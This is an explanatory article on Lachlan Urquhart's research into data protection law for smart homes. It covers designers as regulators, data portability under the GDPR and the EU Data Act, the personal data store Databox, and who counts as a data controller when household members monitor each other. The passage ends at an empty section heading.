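# Lachlan Urquhart on regulating smart homes and domestic Internet of Things devices

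## What does Urquhart study, and why does he think the home is hard to regulate?

Lachlan Urquhart is a technology law scholar at the University of Edinburgh who studies how law applies to networked devices in people's homes, such as thermostats, doorbells, speakers and locks. These devices make up the domestic Internet of Things (IoT), and a home that uses them is a smart home. Data protection law already covers much of what the devices do, and Urquhart wants to know why it often makes so little difference to the people who live with them. He looks for answers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the part of computer science that studies how people use technology and how to design for that use.

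Urquhart trained in both law and computer science. The University of Edinburgh's staff page, *Dr Lachlan D. Urquhart*, lists law degrees from Edinburgh and Strathclyde, a doctorate in computer science from Nottingham, and his present post as Senior Lecturer in Technology Law and Human-Computer Interaction. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards user centric regulation* (2017), he asked what part designers play in regulating new technology. By "user centric regulation" he meant regulation that starts from how people actually interact with a device. His supervisors were Tom Rodden, a computing professor, and Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer. He was a research fellow in IT law at Nottingham's Horizon institute from 2016 to 2018, according to the Scottish Institute for Policing Research's profile, *Lachlan Urquhart*, and then moved to Edinburgh.

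Urquhart still studies the home. In 2024 he, Susan Lechelt, Christopher Boniface and five colleagues published the *Right to Repair Cards*, a tool to help designers make consumer devices that last longer. His newest book, *Accountable Design*, came out in November 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh. It is about bringing legal values into design and includes case studies from homes, cities and biometric systems.

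### How a smart device handles data

When a sensor in a smart thermostat registers movement in the hall, software on the device sends the reading over the home network to a company's server. A database there stores the reading, and a program works out when the house is usually empty. The server then sends back an instruction to turn the heating down. This loop follows a definition by Simon Deakin and colleagues, one of several that Urquhart quotes in *White Noise from the White Goods* (2018). The device on the wall is a small part of the system, and the readings may go beyond the company that sold it. In *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin describes an owner who installs a thermostat and agrees to a dense privacy notice. Within days, the device has built up a picture of the household's routine and is passing it to third parties.

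Combining readings can reveal more than any single reading. In an example from Deakin and colleagues, a smart fridge's food orders and the times someone leaves the house might together disclose that person's religion.

The main law here is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and which the UK kept, with amendments, after leaving the EU. Under Article 4, *Definitions*, personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, called the data subject. Processing covers nearly anything done with the data, including collecting and altering it. Most duties fall on the data controller, who decides, alone or with others, why and how the data is processed. A controller needs a legal ground for processing. Consent is one of several grounds, and it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not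 count. The controller must be able to prove the consent, and the data subject may withdraw it.

Article 25 also requires privacy by design, which means controllers must build data protection into a system from the start, taking account of cost, risk and the state of the art. By default, they may process only the data needed for each specific purpose.

### Designers as regulators

Urquhart starts from the claim that the people who design smart home systems are now regulators. Whether they are depends on the definition of regulation. Philip Selznick's older definition is sustained control by a public agency with a legislative mandate. In *New Directions in Information Technology Law* (2016), Urquhart and Rodden prefer Julia Black's definition, a sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others towards some standard or goal. A designer who sets a thermostat to upload its readings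 by default largely decides what the owner will notice and refuse. But Black's definition requires intention, and an engineer may choose a default simply because it is easiest to build. Urquhart and Rodden also cite Robert Baldwin and Martin Cave's wider definition, which includes unintended control.

The idea that software can work like law is older, and most lawyers know it from Lawrence Lessig. His model has four forces acting on an individual: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which includes code. Andrew Murray objected that individuals are not passive, since they form communities that can make a rule succeed or fail. Urquhart and Rodden think Murray still treats individuals only as nodes in a network. They want lawyers to look at how particular people use a device in a specific room, and human-computer interaction (HCI) has methods for this.

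"Designers are regulators" fairly describes designers' influence, but it fits their legal position under the GDPR less neatly than Urquhart suggests. Article 25 binds controllers. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty by itself, says only that producers of products and services should be encouraged to consider data protection. Urquhart reads the definition of a controller as broad enough to give manufacturers and third-party services a leading role in compliance. That is right for a company that runs the cloud service behind its own thermostat, but wrong for a firm that designs a sensor and never decides what happens to the readings, and for the employee who draws the interface.

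In *Ethical Dimensions of User Centric Regulation*, Urquhart accepts that designers lack legitimacy as regulators, because nobody holds them to the standards of accountability and transparency that apply to the state. He answers that HCI designers work closely with users. They observe people in their own surroundings, develop prototypes with them and revise the prototypes after trials, so they can learn things about a household that a legislator will not.

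This seems at best half an answer. Closeness gives designers knowledge, but a householder who objects to a design decision can neither vote on it nor appeal, and the designer works for the company that profits from it. The best-known examples of participatory design, in which users help to shape a system, come from Scandinavian workplaces, where, as Urquhart notes, labour law gave it a mandate. The buyer of a video doorbell has no comparable legal backing. Daithí Mac Síthigh, who reviewed a companion working paper for Jotwell in 2016, admired the project but suspected that some readers would think the Scandinavian model went too far.

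Designers did not all see regulation as their job. In *Smart Cities* (2015), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, Urquhart and Ewa Luger described focus groups in which designers planned systems such as a home energy manager. The researchers then handed out cards explaining the coming data protection rules. The designers mostly cared about protecting users but saw legal compliance as a separate matter for lawyers, and one systems architect called regulation "an afterthought". Yet when asked to design for explicit consent, all of them reduced the flow of data by default and preferred local storage to automatic upload, a preference close to Urquhart's later work on personal data stores. The cards evidently helped, though the designers were not under the pressure of having to release a product.

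### Three ideas from design

Urquhart and Rodden bring three HCI concepts into law. One is provenance, the recorded history of an object. Their household examples include Brad the Toaster, an art project in which a toaster can offer itself for sale on eBay if its owner seldom uses it, and its usage history goes with it to the next owner. That history is partly about the previous owner, who may have a right to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR. Urquhart and Rodden ask whether deletion has to be all or nothing, and mention expiry dates and gradual decay as alternatives. They also want the interests of the object as a cultural artefact to be weighed in the decision. This is hard to justify in law, because Article 17 makes exceptions for free expression and for archiving in the public interest, and a toaster's usage log would rarely qualify for either. They also ask a better, more practical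 question, which is who the data controller is after an object has had three owners.

An affordance is a possible use that arises from an object's properties and the abilities of the person using it. Urquhart and his colleagues take the term from the design theorist Donald Norman, along with signifiers, which are cues to a possible use, and mental models, which are people's own ideas of how a thing works. A smart lock, for example, lets a parent open the door from the office and check when a teenager came home. Blase Ur and colleagues asked 13 teenagers and 11 parents in the United States about such locks and entrance cameras. They found broad support for connected locks, but also found that monitoring could damage trust and that teenagers would find ways around it. This matters to lawyers because a rule written for "the user" overlooks the different powers that one design gives to different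 members of a family.

Steve Benford and colleagues devised the trajectories framework for theatre and for games played across a city. A designer plans an ideal path through an experience, participants wander off it, and the design has to bring them back. Urquhart and Rodden apply four elements of the framework to consent for a smart thermostat.

- Time: the company could spread its explanations over the years of use and ask again at moments that mean something to the household, such as the arrival of an energy bill.
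- Actors: the design should account for the other companies that receive data, and for visitors as well as residents.
- Space: some occupants may want more control over their own traces in the heating profile, particularly where there is tension at home.
- Interface: a beep or a light could announce a new use of data, and a wave of the hand could signal agreement.

This is their most practical proposal, and it addresses the real problem of companies asking for everything at once on the day of unboxing. They offer it as a way of thinking and report no trial of it. The gestures look doubtful because a beep cannot explain which company wants the data or why, and in a shared living room the data controller would still have to prove who waved.

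### What thirteen experts told him

For his doctorate, Urquhart also interviewed 13 leading British experts in the spring of 2016, for an average of 44 minutes each. Six were lawyers, with an average of 14 years' experience, and seven were technologists, with an average of 32. Urquhart gave them pseudonyms. These interviews are separate from the security study in Chen and Urquhart's *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things*.

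The lawyers understood the IoT loosely. Campbell, an academic, took it to mean anything that connects to the internet and is not an ordinary computer, while Findlay, a consultant, included the smartphone as the hub of the connected home. The technologists were more exact but agreed less. Magnus, a chief technology officer, considered the IoT mostly hype, a new label for older ideas. Iain, a professor of interaction design, spoke of data that flows through everyday practices and is hard to assign to one person because several people often produce it together. Allan, who works on digital identity, focused on the interface. The owner of a smart bulb can switch it on and off, but very probably cannot control what it sends to the cloud. Allan's account is the most useful for regulation because it identifies the control that the owner lacks.

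The lawyers liked the principle of privacy by design, but the interviewees described many obstacles to it. Iain no longer knew what people meant by privacy. Kenneth, an engineer, doubted that industry understood the phrase "privacy by design" at all. Innes, a lawyer, expected it to be hard to identify the data controller when landlords, tenants, platforms and service providers all use the same data for their own purposes. Ewan, a partner in a law firm, said that the start-ups he met were short of money and thinking about investors. Hamish, a security consultant, had seen small firms put off security until version 2, when decisions made in version 1 meant it was too late. Campbell worried that technical measures might replace legal protections instead of implementing them, as had happened, badly, with digital locks on copyright works.

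Some of this comes from a lack of information, which regulators can address. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its final *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2026), which covers controller roles and data protection by design. But guidance will not change Magnus's mind, because he already understood that the law required him to minimise data. He objected because his business model relied on collecting more. Urquhart's programme of translating law for designers can do little about that kind of resistance.

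The interviews also have limits as evidence. They took place two years before the GDPR applied. Urquhart chose interviewees for their seniority, and none spoke as an ordinary householder. His evidence about family life in these early works comes mainly from other researchers' studies, which is a little awkward for an argument that rests on closeness to users.

### Why the home is different

A website has a page for a privacy notice, but some connected devices have nowhere to show one. Allan described how users have fewer controls on smartphones than in browsers, fewer still on devices with an app, and none on ambient sensors. The usual remedy is to put the notice on a phone, but Findlay asked how the company would know that the phone belongs to the person whose data the device collects. In 2016, a group of 25 data protection regulators examined connected devices and found that 59 per cent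 came without an adequate explanation of how personal information was collected, used and disclosed, and 72 per cent came without any explanation of how customers could delete it.

Where a notice exists, few people read it. Urquhart and Rodden cite an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that an American would need 201 hours a year to read every privacy policy that applied to them. Reading them would not help much, because the terms are not negotiable. Blair, who runs a law firm, gave the example of a £250 thermostat. If the company changes its terms after the sale, the owner can accept them or lose the use of the device, so it is hard to call that consent freely given. Urquhart and Rodden regard informed consent through standard terms as a legal fiction. They still want to keep consent, and they reject the proposal to regulate only the use of data and not its collection. The ICO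 has also kept consent. Its announcement, *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026), lists how companies ask for informed consent among the subjects of the new guidance.

Even a perfect notice would reach only the person who set up the device. Innes contrasted a fitness band, which has one wearer and one account, with a building full of sensors that record many people. A home is more like the building, because partners, children, lodgers, guests and tradespeople all pass the same camera. They are also not equals. For example, a parent may be watching a teenager, or one partner may control the heating. Urquhart later called the data that arises from such relationships "interpersonal data".

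Offices share several of these features, including sensors without screens and people with power over others. But an office has an employer, which is plainly a data controller under the GDPR, and staff and regulators can take complaints to it. In a home, the nearest equivalent is usually the person who installed the device and holds the account, and the GDPR does not apply to that person's purely household activity.

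## Can people take their smart home data with them?

Ana and Ben share a flat. Ben bought the learning thermostat, and each of them has an account on its app. Over two winters, the software has learned a heating schedule that suits them both. Ana is moving out and wants the thermostat in her new flat to start from the data the old one recorded about her.

Article 20 of the GDPR seems to cover her situation. It gives data subjects the right to data portability, which lets them obtain their personal data from one data controller and take it to another. In *Realising the right to data portability for the domestic Internet of things*, published nine months before the GDPR applied, Urquhart, Sailaja and McAuley (2017) predicted what the right would mean for devices like Ben's thermostat. They found the right narrower than it first appears, and they wanted to redesign smart home systems so that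 people would seldom need it.

### What Article 20 gives a departing flatmate

Article 20 gives people a right to receive their data and a right to transmit it. The thermostat company must give Ana her data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, such as a CSV file. She may then pass the file to another company without hindrance, or have the first company send it directly where technically feasible. A recital encourages companies to develop interoperable formats, but they do not have to run compatible systems, and Article 20 does not oblige the new company to import Ana's data.

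Both rights apply only to automated processing based on the person's consent or on a contract with that person. Ana has her own account, so she probably qualifies. If only Ben had accepted the terms, the company would need another legal ground for handling readings about Ana, most likely its "legitimate interests", and Article 20 does not cover data processed on that ground. Urquhart and colleagues list the condition and note that people whom a device records may never have consented. They do not add that a lodger or partner without an account may therefore have no portability right.

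The data must also "concern" the person who asks for it. This excludes anonymised data but includes pseudonymised data that the company can link to that person. Readings from a shared hallway concern both Ana and Ben. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that then issued guidance on data protection, favoured a loose interpretation of "concern". For example, a customer could obtain her call records even though they showed other people's numbers. By the same reasoning, Ana can ask for the hallway readings even though they also record Ben.

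The main difficulty is the requirement that Ana "provided" the data. The Working Party counted what people type in, such as an email address, and what a device observes as they use it, but not what the company infers from those observations. Urquhart and colleagues apply this to a Nest thermostat. The record of occupants' movements may fall within the right, but the heating schedule that an algorithm derives from it does not. Ana might therefore get two winters of timestamps, but not the schedule she wanted. The ICO's *How do we help people exercise their rights?*, part of its 2026 guidance, likewise excludes information that a company creates from what someone has given it.

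A new company could try to work out a schedule from the old readings, but it would probably do better to start again, because the readings come from a different building and include data about Ben. Ana also has the right of access under Article 15, which Urquhart and colleagues mention only in passing. This right covers inferred data, so the company that inferred the schedule would have to show it to her as far as it is personal data about her. The company would not have to supply it in a form that another thermostat could load.

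The company has a month to act on Ana's request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give reasons within a month, and Ana can then complain to the regulator or go to court. Ana pays nothing unless the company can show that her request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The company may ask her to prove who she is.

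Proving identity is harder for someone without an account. The ICO says that unregistered users also have data protection rights, but a company that cannot identify a person need not collect extra information just to answer their request. If a motion sensor records that somebody crossed the hall at 7.10, Ana may be unable to prove it was her.

Portability must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, including Ben. In the Working Party's view, Ana's new company could hold readings about him if it used them only to serve her household purposes, and could not use them to send him marketing. The Working Party also suggested tools that let people select their own data and exclude everyone else's. Such tools work for a list of contacts, but not for readings from a hallway sensor that never recorded which person it detected.

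*Shared and competing rights*, by the design studio Projects by IF, describes a more cautious arrangement, which the studio tested with members of the public. An imaginary service called Squid let people download their home's internet history only if everyone registered at the address agreed, and offered mediation if they did not. People liked the idea of being considered when someone else moved data about them, though the studio doubted that alerting them would always be practical. Under such a rule, Ben could block Ana's request out of spite.

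Porting data also does not delete the original. Urquhart and colleagues imagine a teenager who wants portability over a door sensor's records so that parents cannot track the teenager's comings and goings. A copy alone would not prevent this. The teenager would also need the records erased under Article 17, and someone would still have to stop the sensor from recording.

### Databox and other personal stores

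Urquhart and colleagues propose to reverse the arrangement. In a personal information management system (PIMS), the user keeps the data in a store and companies ask to use it there. Their main example for the home is Databox, a small networked computer that sits in the house. McAuley was not a neutral judge of it, as he had co-written the 2011 proposal on which Databox builds. Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree (2018), in *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things*, describe how the system works. With Ben's thermostat connected, it would go like this:

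1. The thermostat's readings go into their own encrypted store on the box. Every other device has a separate store, so an intruder who opens one does not get the rest.
2. A heating company offers an app with a manifest, which sets out the purpose of the processing, the data sources it needs and the risks. A short plain-language layer comes first, followed by the information the GDPR requires and then the full legal terms.
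3. Ana and Ben decide which sources the app may use and how often it may read them. The box turns their choices into rules and enforces them. Without a completed manifest, the app cannot run.
4. The app does its calculations on the box. If it sends anything to the company, it sends the result and leaves the raw readings behind, and the flatmates can look at the result first.
5. The box logs every query, every command to a device and every transfer out. The flatmates can inspect the log and stop the app.

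This is edge computing, in which processing happens in or near the home. Urquhart later studied security tools that work in a similar way. If a household switched heating companies, the new company would not need the old one's files, because it could offer an app that runs on the same readings. The arrangement suits Ben, who stays with the box, better than Ana, who leaves it behind. But Databox lets people share data between boxes in different homes, so Ana could take a copy if she had her own box.

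Local processing keeps raw readings in the home, but companies can still receive conclusions drawn from them. One of the example apps calculates a home insurance quote. It uses electricity readings to estimate how likely the house is to be occupied at each time of day, combines this with location, alarm and door data, and sends the insurer a single score. In the Databox paper, Urquhart and colleagues admit that a company with several apps could build a detailed profile from such results, and suggest further apps to warn users about it. They also accept that Databox cannot govern a device that sends its readings to the manufacturer's cloud first. In that case, the householder still depends on the manufacturer's terms.

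The portability paper reviews four other systems, none of them so well suited to sensors.

| System | Where the data sits | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Mydex | A cloud store that only the user can open | Moves data in and out in several formats; lets the user authorise organisations to connect |
| Higgins | A cloud store | Exports files but offers no method of loading them into another service |
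| ownCloud | The user's own server | Copes mainly with simple material such as photos and files |
| Locker Project | The user's own computer | Lets chosen apps draw on data such as photos, contacts and account details |

Databox did not become an ordinary household product. In 2019, BBC researchers used it to build the BBC Box, a prototype that gathered a person's media data in one place at home. Personal data stores had struggled to find users well before that. The Databox paper cites a count of more than one new store or similar service a week in 2013, but describes public uptake as problematic.

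### Why so few people carry their data

Urquhart and colleagues anticipated many of the difficulties. Privacy enthusiasts may be happy to write a script to reformat a file, but most people want to just press a button. Databox would add more choices to a set-up that already has too many. In Impact Research's *IoT citizen jury report*, members of the British public also found themselves making such choices for others, as Ben might for Ana.

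People also give a small benefit now more weight than a larger one later, which economics calls hyperbolic discounting. They will usually choose a warm home tonight over control of their data next year. Trust is another obstacle. Some people would rather leave their data with a company they know than manage it themselves, and others worry about keeping so much data in one place.

Even a willing user runs into inconsistent formats, since two companies may record the same movement in different ways. Their privacy policies may also differ, so data that one company kept private may become visible on the other's service. In 2017, the authors knew of no technical answer for data about several people. Databox's later design partly addresses this problem. It gives each member of the household an account and can require everyone's agreement before anybody deletes shared data. This stops Ana from deleting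 Ben's heating records without his agreement, but it also lets him stop her from removing herself from them.

Early tests of the right to data portability supported the more pessimistic predictions. *How portable is portable?* (2018) examined the responses to 230 real requests to all kinds of services. It found a mixture of file formats, some of which did not meet the GDPR's requirements, and data controllers who confused one right with another. A year later Galindo, Lis and colleagues, then at University College London, tested two fitness trackers and two smart speakers. They obtained some of their data from the companies but could not move it to another device, and the companies told them that direct transfer was not possible. This was not necessarily unlawful, because the GDPR requires direct transfer only where it is technically feasible.

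The same team read 160 privacy policies from companies that sell connected devices in the UK. Only 39 per cent mentioned portability, and none explained how a customer could import data. The lack of import instructions seems the most telling result, because the right to take data away is of little use if no other company accepts it. *The exercisability of the right to data portability* (Turner, Galindo Quintero and colleagues, 2021) later reported the research in a journal. The sample of devices was tiny and included no thermostat, and companies may have improved since 2019. But Tanczer and Turner (2024), drawing on interviews with 28 device users, 11 experts and eight policymakers, still concluded that people valued the right in principle and that it was meaningless if they could not exercise it.

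### Business models

Urquhart and colleagues think fear of fines, which can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of global turnover, is more likely to change companies than customer demand. They doubt that regulators have enough staff to make the threat credible, and they worry about regulators' reluctance to hold back a young industry. Manufacturers also have a reason to move slowly on common standards, since each would like its own platform to run the home.

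Some supporters of personal stores would let people sell their data. Urquhart and colleagues object that privacy is a human right in the EU, which nobody can lose through a sale, and that talk of "owning" data makes it sound like a commodity. They worry particularly about households that cannot afford heating. If these households could sell their energy readings, privacy would become a privilege of better-off people. The objection is a good one, although their own review shows little difference between a store that controls access to data and one that charges for it.

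They end by asking why companies should collect so much data. A company could take small samples from people who have agreed, or analyse data on the device and receive only statistics, and nobody would then need portability. This is a more convincing way to protect privacy than the right to portability, but it does not help Ana. If the thermostat did all its learning on the device and sent nothing out, the company would have no data to give her, and her schedule would stay with Ben. To support switching, a design needs to include an export function as well as limit collection, because one that only limits collection can lock people in just as firmly.

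### The EU Data Act and the UK's smart data powers

The EU has since passed the Data Act, which deals directly with connected products. Since September 2025, it has entitled users to the data their products generate, free of charge and, where feasible, continuously and in real time. Users can also have the company send the data to a third party. The right covers non-personal data and does not depend on consent or contract. For these reasons, *The right to data portability in the fair data economy*, written while the law was still a proposal, describes its legal basis as broader than the GDPR's. Products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026 must make the data directly accessible to the user where that is relevant and technically feasible.

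This answers much of the technical complaint in the portability paper, but not the complaint about inferences, because a recital to the Data Act excludes information that a company derives from the data through further investment. Ana's heating schedule is probably excluded again. The Act also bars the largest platforms, which the EU designates as gatekeepers, from receiving data under it. Google is one, so Ben could not use the Act to send his readings to a Nest account, though he could still try Article 20.

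Nor is Ana clearly a "user". The Act defines a user as someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it for a time, or receives a related service. Ben owns the thermostat and plainly qualifies. Ana has to argue that her account on the app makes her a recipient of the service. If a landlord had installed the thermostat and the lease gave both tenants the use of it, she would have a better case. Ben cannot simply demand readings about Ana, since the company needs a ground under the GDPR before it hands over another person's data. All the same, the newer law is easier to use for the person who bought the device than for the person who leaves. (Whether Ben might himself owe Ana duties as a data controller is a separate question.)

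The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would amend both the GDPR and the Data Act, but the changes would not obviously help her. In April 2026, member states were discussing the Data Act's rules on cloud switching, data intermediaries and reuse by public bodies, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). They agreed their position on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they chose to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. A narrower definition could take pseudonymous sensor readings out of Article 20 altogether. Member states also want to protect trade secrets, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and companies can already cite trade secrets to resist some requests under the Data Act. The changes were not yet law on 21 October. Two weeks earlier, Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten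 entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) had described the camps in the European Parliament as still far apart.

Ana has fewer rights if the flat is in Britain. Urquhart and colleagues feared that Brexit might end people's right to portability. The UK kept Article 20, but the EU Data Act does not apply there. Instead, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up "smart data" schemes, which would require companies in a chosen sector to share customer data with the customer or someone the customer authorises. These schemes resemble midata, a British programme that Urquhart and colleagues discuss in the portability paper, but midata was voluntary and the new schemes would be legally binding. Ana would have no right against a thermostat company under the 2025 Act until ministers made regulations that cover it.

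Better rules would still have to work in a household where Ben controls the device. Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026), in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, studied a much harsher version of this problem in Jordan, before and after its 2023 data protection law. They compared 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025, among householders, domestic workers, officials and activists. People had become more aware of privacy, but the law was unclear about how it applied inside the home, and because it did not mention cameras, some employers assumed they were allowed. "They know the apps... I just follow," one domestic worker said. The researchers did not test portability, and Jordan's sponsorship system ties a migrant worker to an employer far more tightly than a lease ties two flatmates. Ana would face a mild form of the same problem if Ben removed her from the app on the day she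 left, before she had asked for anything.

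## Who is responsible when household members clash over a smart device?

So far, Ana has had to deal with the thermostat company, but Ben may hold information about her too. If his app shows movement in the hall, he can work out when she came home, and she might want to ask him what he has looked at or tell him to delete the data. The GDPR would give her those rights only if Ben is a data controller and the household exemption, which excludes purely personal or household activity from the GDPR, does not apply to him.

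*Domesticating Data*, a 2019 book chapter by Flintham, Goulden and colleagues, including Urquhart and Dominic Price, calls readings like these interpersonal data because they come out of household relationships and can affect them. Its first example is a 2012 American news story in which a father reportedly learned that his daughter was pregnant because a shop had started sending the family advertisements for baby products. The chapter focuses more on what the father found out than on how much the company knew, which is the usual point of the story. It cites research in which people worried more about those they knew best seeing their data than about strangers seeing it. A password that keeps strangers out gives little protection against someone who shares the account.

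### John, Mary and the family account

In 2019, Amazon and Google managed this problem by giving family members fixed roles. Amazon Household allowed two adults, four teenagers and four children, so three adult flatmates could not share one. Google's family group allowed six members, and one person, the family manager, decided who belonged and could delete the group. Nobody could be in two Google family groups at once, so a child with separated parents could be in only one parent's group. On Amazon, either adult could remove the other, who then could not rejoin.

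Flintham and colleagues warn that a partner or child without the main account may have no recourse if the system exposes something private. That overstates the legal problem, because people without an account still have rights under the GDPR. But they do face a practical problem, since they often lack the app and the password.

The chapter explores such problems through design fiction, short invented stories that raise questions about a technology. In one story, John has moved out of the family home, where his estranged wife Mary still lives with their three children. He set up the account for the house and still manages it. One evening, he notices somebody has watched an action film that Mary would never choose. He starts checking when she turns off the lights and uses the shower and oven, and he watches the doorbell camera after work. Then he asks her why the electric toothbrush was used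 twice the night before.

Mary's lawyer thinks John has a case for keeping control because he still pays half the mortgage. So Mary sends him, as a data controller, a subject access request for all the data he holds about her. He must answer within 72 hours or risk the GDPR's maximum fine.

The deadline is legally wrong, since John would normally have a month to answer an access request. The mistake may come from the 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach, which *On the Principle of Accountability* (Urquhart and Chen, 2020) gives. It is also hard to imagine a regulator imposing such a fine on a man in a rented flat, and paying the mortgage does not settle who controls the data. The larger difficulty is that an access request would get Mary a copy of the data but would not stop John from watching. Flintham and colleagues acknowledge that she is using the right for something other than its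 intended purpose.

### How data protection law entered the home

The story assumes that John is a data controller. In their 2020 article *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?*, Chen, Edwards, Urquhart and Derek McAuley explain how that became plausible. They trace two lines of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, one narrowing the household exemption and the other widening joint control.

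The main case on the exemption is *Ryneš* (2014). After repeated attacks by unknown people, a man put up a camera that filmed his home and part of the public space outside. The recordings helped to identify suspects. The court held that filming even part of a public space was not a purely household activity, although he was protecting his family. The camera could still be lawful, but he needed a legal ground for filming, and the court suggested that protecting his family and property could be a legitimate interest. In a 2019 case about cameras in the shared parts of a block of flats, the court added that a controller should consider, for example, whether filming only at night would be enough.

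An English court reached a similar result in *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), where a woman complained about her neighbour's Ring doorbell and cameras. The judge treated the neighbour as a data controller. She accepted that he could use cameras to prevent crime, but found that they picked up sound from much further away than this purpose required. She also found that he had harassed the woman. It was a county court decision, so other courts do not have to follow it.

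Under these cases, John probably loses the exemption for any footage his doorbell camera takes of the street. The oven, shower and toothbrush are harder, because *Ryneš* did not decide whether the exemption covers a device that records only the inside of a home. The court's adviser in that case, the Advocate General, described personal activities as ones that do not significantly intrude on other people's private lives. He thought that surveillance inside a house might still count as a household activity. John could rely on that, but he should probably lose because he no longer belongs to the household he is watching.

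The second line of cases concerns joint controllers, who decide together why and how data is processed. In the *Jehovah's Witnesses* case (2018), members of the community took notes on the people they visited while preaching door to door. The court held that the community was a joint controller because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it gave no written instructions about the notes and never saw them. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which made visitors' browsers send data to Facebook. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, though the shop had no access to it.

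Chen and colleagues see little technical difference between adding that button and switching on a smart device. In their terms, the householder has operational control, which means choosing which parts of the system run. The developers have schematic control, which means setting the structure of the data and the rules by which the parts communicate. When the householder plugs in the device, the two forms of control together start the data collection, and the householder and developers don't have to negotiate.

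The comparison is good but incomplete. In *Fashion ID*, the court also relied on a shared commercial purpose, since the shop got publicity and Facebook got data. Someone who buys a speaker to play music has no comparable interest in what the manufacturer learns about a visitor. John, however, has his own purpose, to find out what Mary is doing, and this makes him look like a controller even without the wide reading of joint control.

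### Who would have to answer Mary?

Urquhart and Chen call a person who processes others' data with a smart device at home a domestic data controller. They set out who would then have to show compliance with the GDPR under its accountability principle. In simplified form, with "company" standing for any other controller, the answer is:

| | Householder is the only controller | Householder and company are both controllers | Company is the only controller |
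|---|---|---|---|
| Purely domestic use | Nobody | Company | Does not arise |
| Any other use | Householder | Both | Company |

John's case belongs in the middle column if the company that runs the family account is also a controller. The company then has to account to Mary, and so does John unless his spying counts as purely domestic. Either way, she could send her request to the company, which probably has better records than John and has staff to answer it. The top left box would matter if the devices kept everything on a computer that only John controlled. He would then have no duties to her under the GDPR if a court accepted that his use was domestic.

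Urquhart and Chen give the example of a smart thermostat in a guest room where a relative is staying. It sends the room's temperature to the manufacturer's server, and only the homeowner can see the readings. If the readings are personal data and the use is purely household, the homeowner is exempt. Must the manufacturer then ensure that the homeowner has a legal ground for looking at the readings, and that somebody has told the guest about them?

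Urquhart and Chen find two possible readings of the exemption and leave the choice to regulators and courts. It may remove those duties for everyone, or only for the homeowner, leaving the manufacturer to carry out whatever the homeowner has not done. The second reading protects the guest better, but a manufacturer cannot know who is sleeping in the room or why the homeowner opened the app. It could reasonably be held responsible for what it designs, such as a notice on the thermostat or a guest setting that stops the history from being saved.

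A company that only stores readings on the homeowner's behalf may be a processor, which acts on a controller's instructions. The table has no column for processors. Van de Sloot (2023), in *Home is where the heart is*, points out that such a company would have duties towards a controller who, because of the exemption, does not legally exist.

### Would the law put people off protecting themselves?

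Chen and colleagues worry most about people who buy technology to make their homes safer. Two of their examples are Databox, which stores a household's data at home, and Defence Against Dark Artefacts (DADA), a research system that monitors the home network for devices behaving strangely. Such a system may record the phones of visitors and neighbours. Its owner could therefore fall outside the household exemption and become a joint controller, with duties towards the neighbours. If this discourages people from using such tools, a strict reading of data protection law could make homes less private and secure.

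Keeping the data local might not prevent a user from being a joint controller. In *Exploring the limits of joint control*, Rossello and Dewitte (2021) tested the argument on COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. They concluded that a user could in theory be a joint controller with the national health authority, whether the app's system was centralised or decentralised. They described this as a theoretical exercise, not a finding about any real app.

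The legal risk is real, but Chen and colleagues offer no evidence that it has deterred anybody. Householders who have never heard of joint control are unlikely to be deterred by it. Enforcement has also been light. According to van de Sloot, EU regulators said in 2013 that they had concentrated almost entirely on companies and professionals. Deterrence seems more plausible for small developers, who are more likely to take legal advice and cannot use the household exemption.

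The argument is stronger if Mary has the camera. Suppose she points a doorbell camera at the street to record John's unwanted visits. Under *Ryneš*, she is more clearly a data controller than he is when he watches her oven, and he could send her an access request. The rule is badly targeted because it puts legal duties on Mary more readily than on John.

The court has said that joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is enough. The GDPR expects joint controllers to agree who does what, but a householder and a manufacturer may never have discussed it. The court's test looks at the stages at which each party was involved and how much. This is useful for dividing compensation after something has gone wrong, but less so for deciding beforehand who must inform a visitor. A data subject can also exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers,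 whatever the controllers have agreed.

They propose matching duties to each kind of control. Householders would have to avoid abusing the system, for example to monitor their neighbours' online activity. Manufacturers, who have "input control" over what devices collect, would have to avoid collecting too much data. Developers with schematic control would have to prevent unauthorised sharing between parts of the system. National laws could also restrict some data subjects' rights to protect householders, though rules would then differ between countries.

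Chen and colleagues draw three reasons for the household exemption from official documents dating back to a Swedish law of 1982. Regulating private individuals would burden them unfairly, it would be unnecessary because the risk to others is small, and it would be invasive because people would have to disclose things like diaries. They suggest weighing these reasons instead of asking only whether an activity is domestic. John would then have a weak claim to the exemption, because it is not unfair to expect him to stop spying, the risk to Mary is serious, and he would mainly have to disclose what he has collected about her. The proposal is still a sketch, and they call for more research, but a simple duty not to abuse operational control would suit John's case better than the full list of controller duties.

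### The case for leaving householders out

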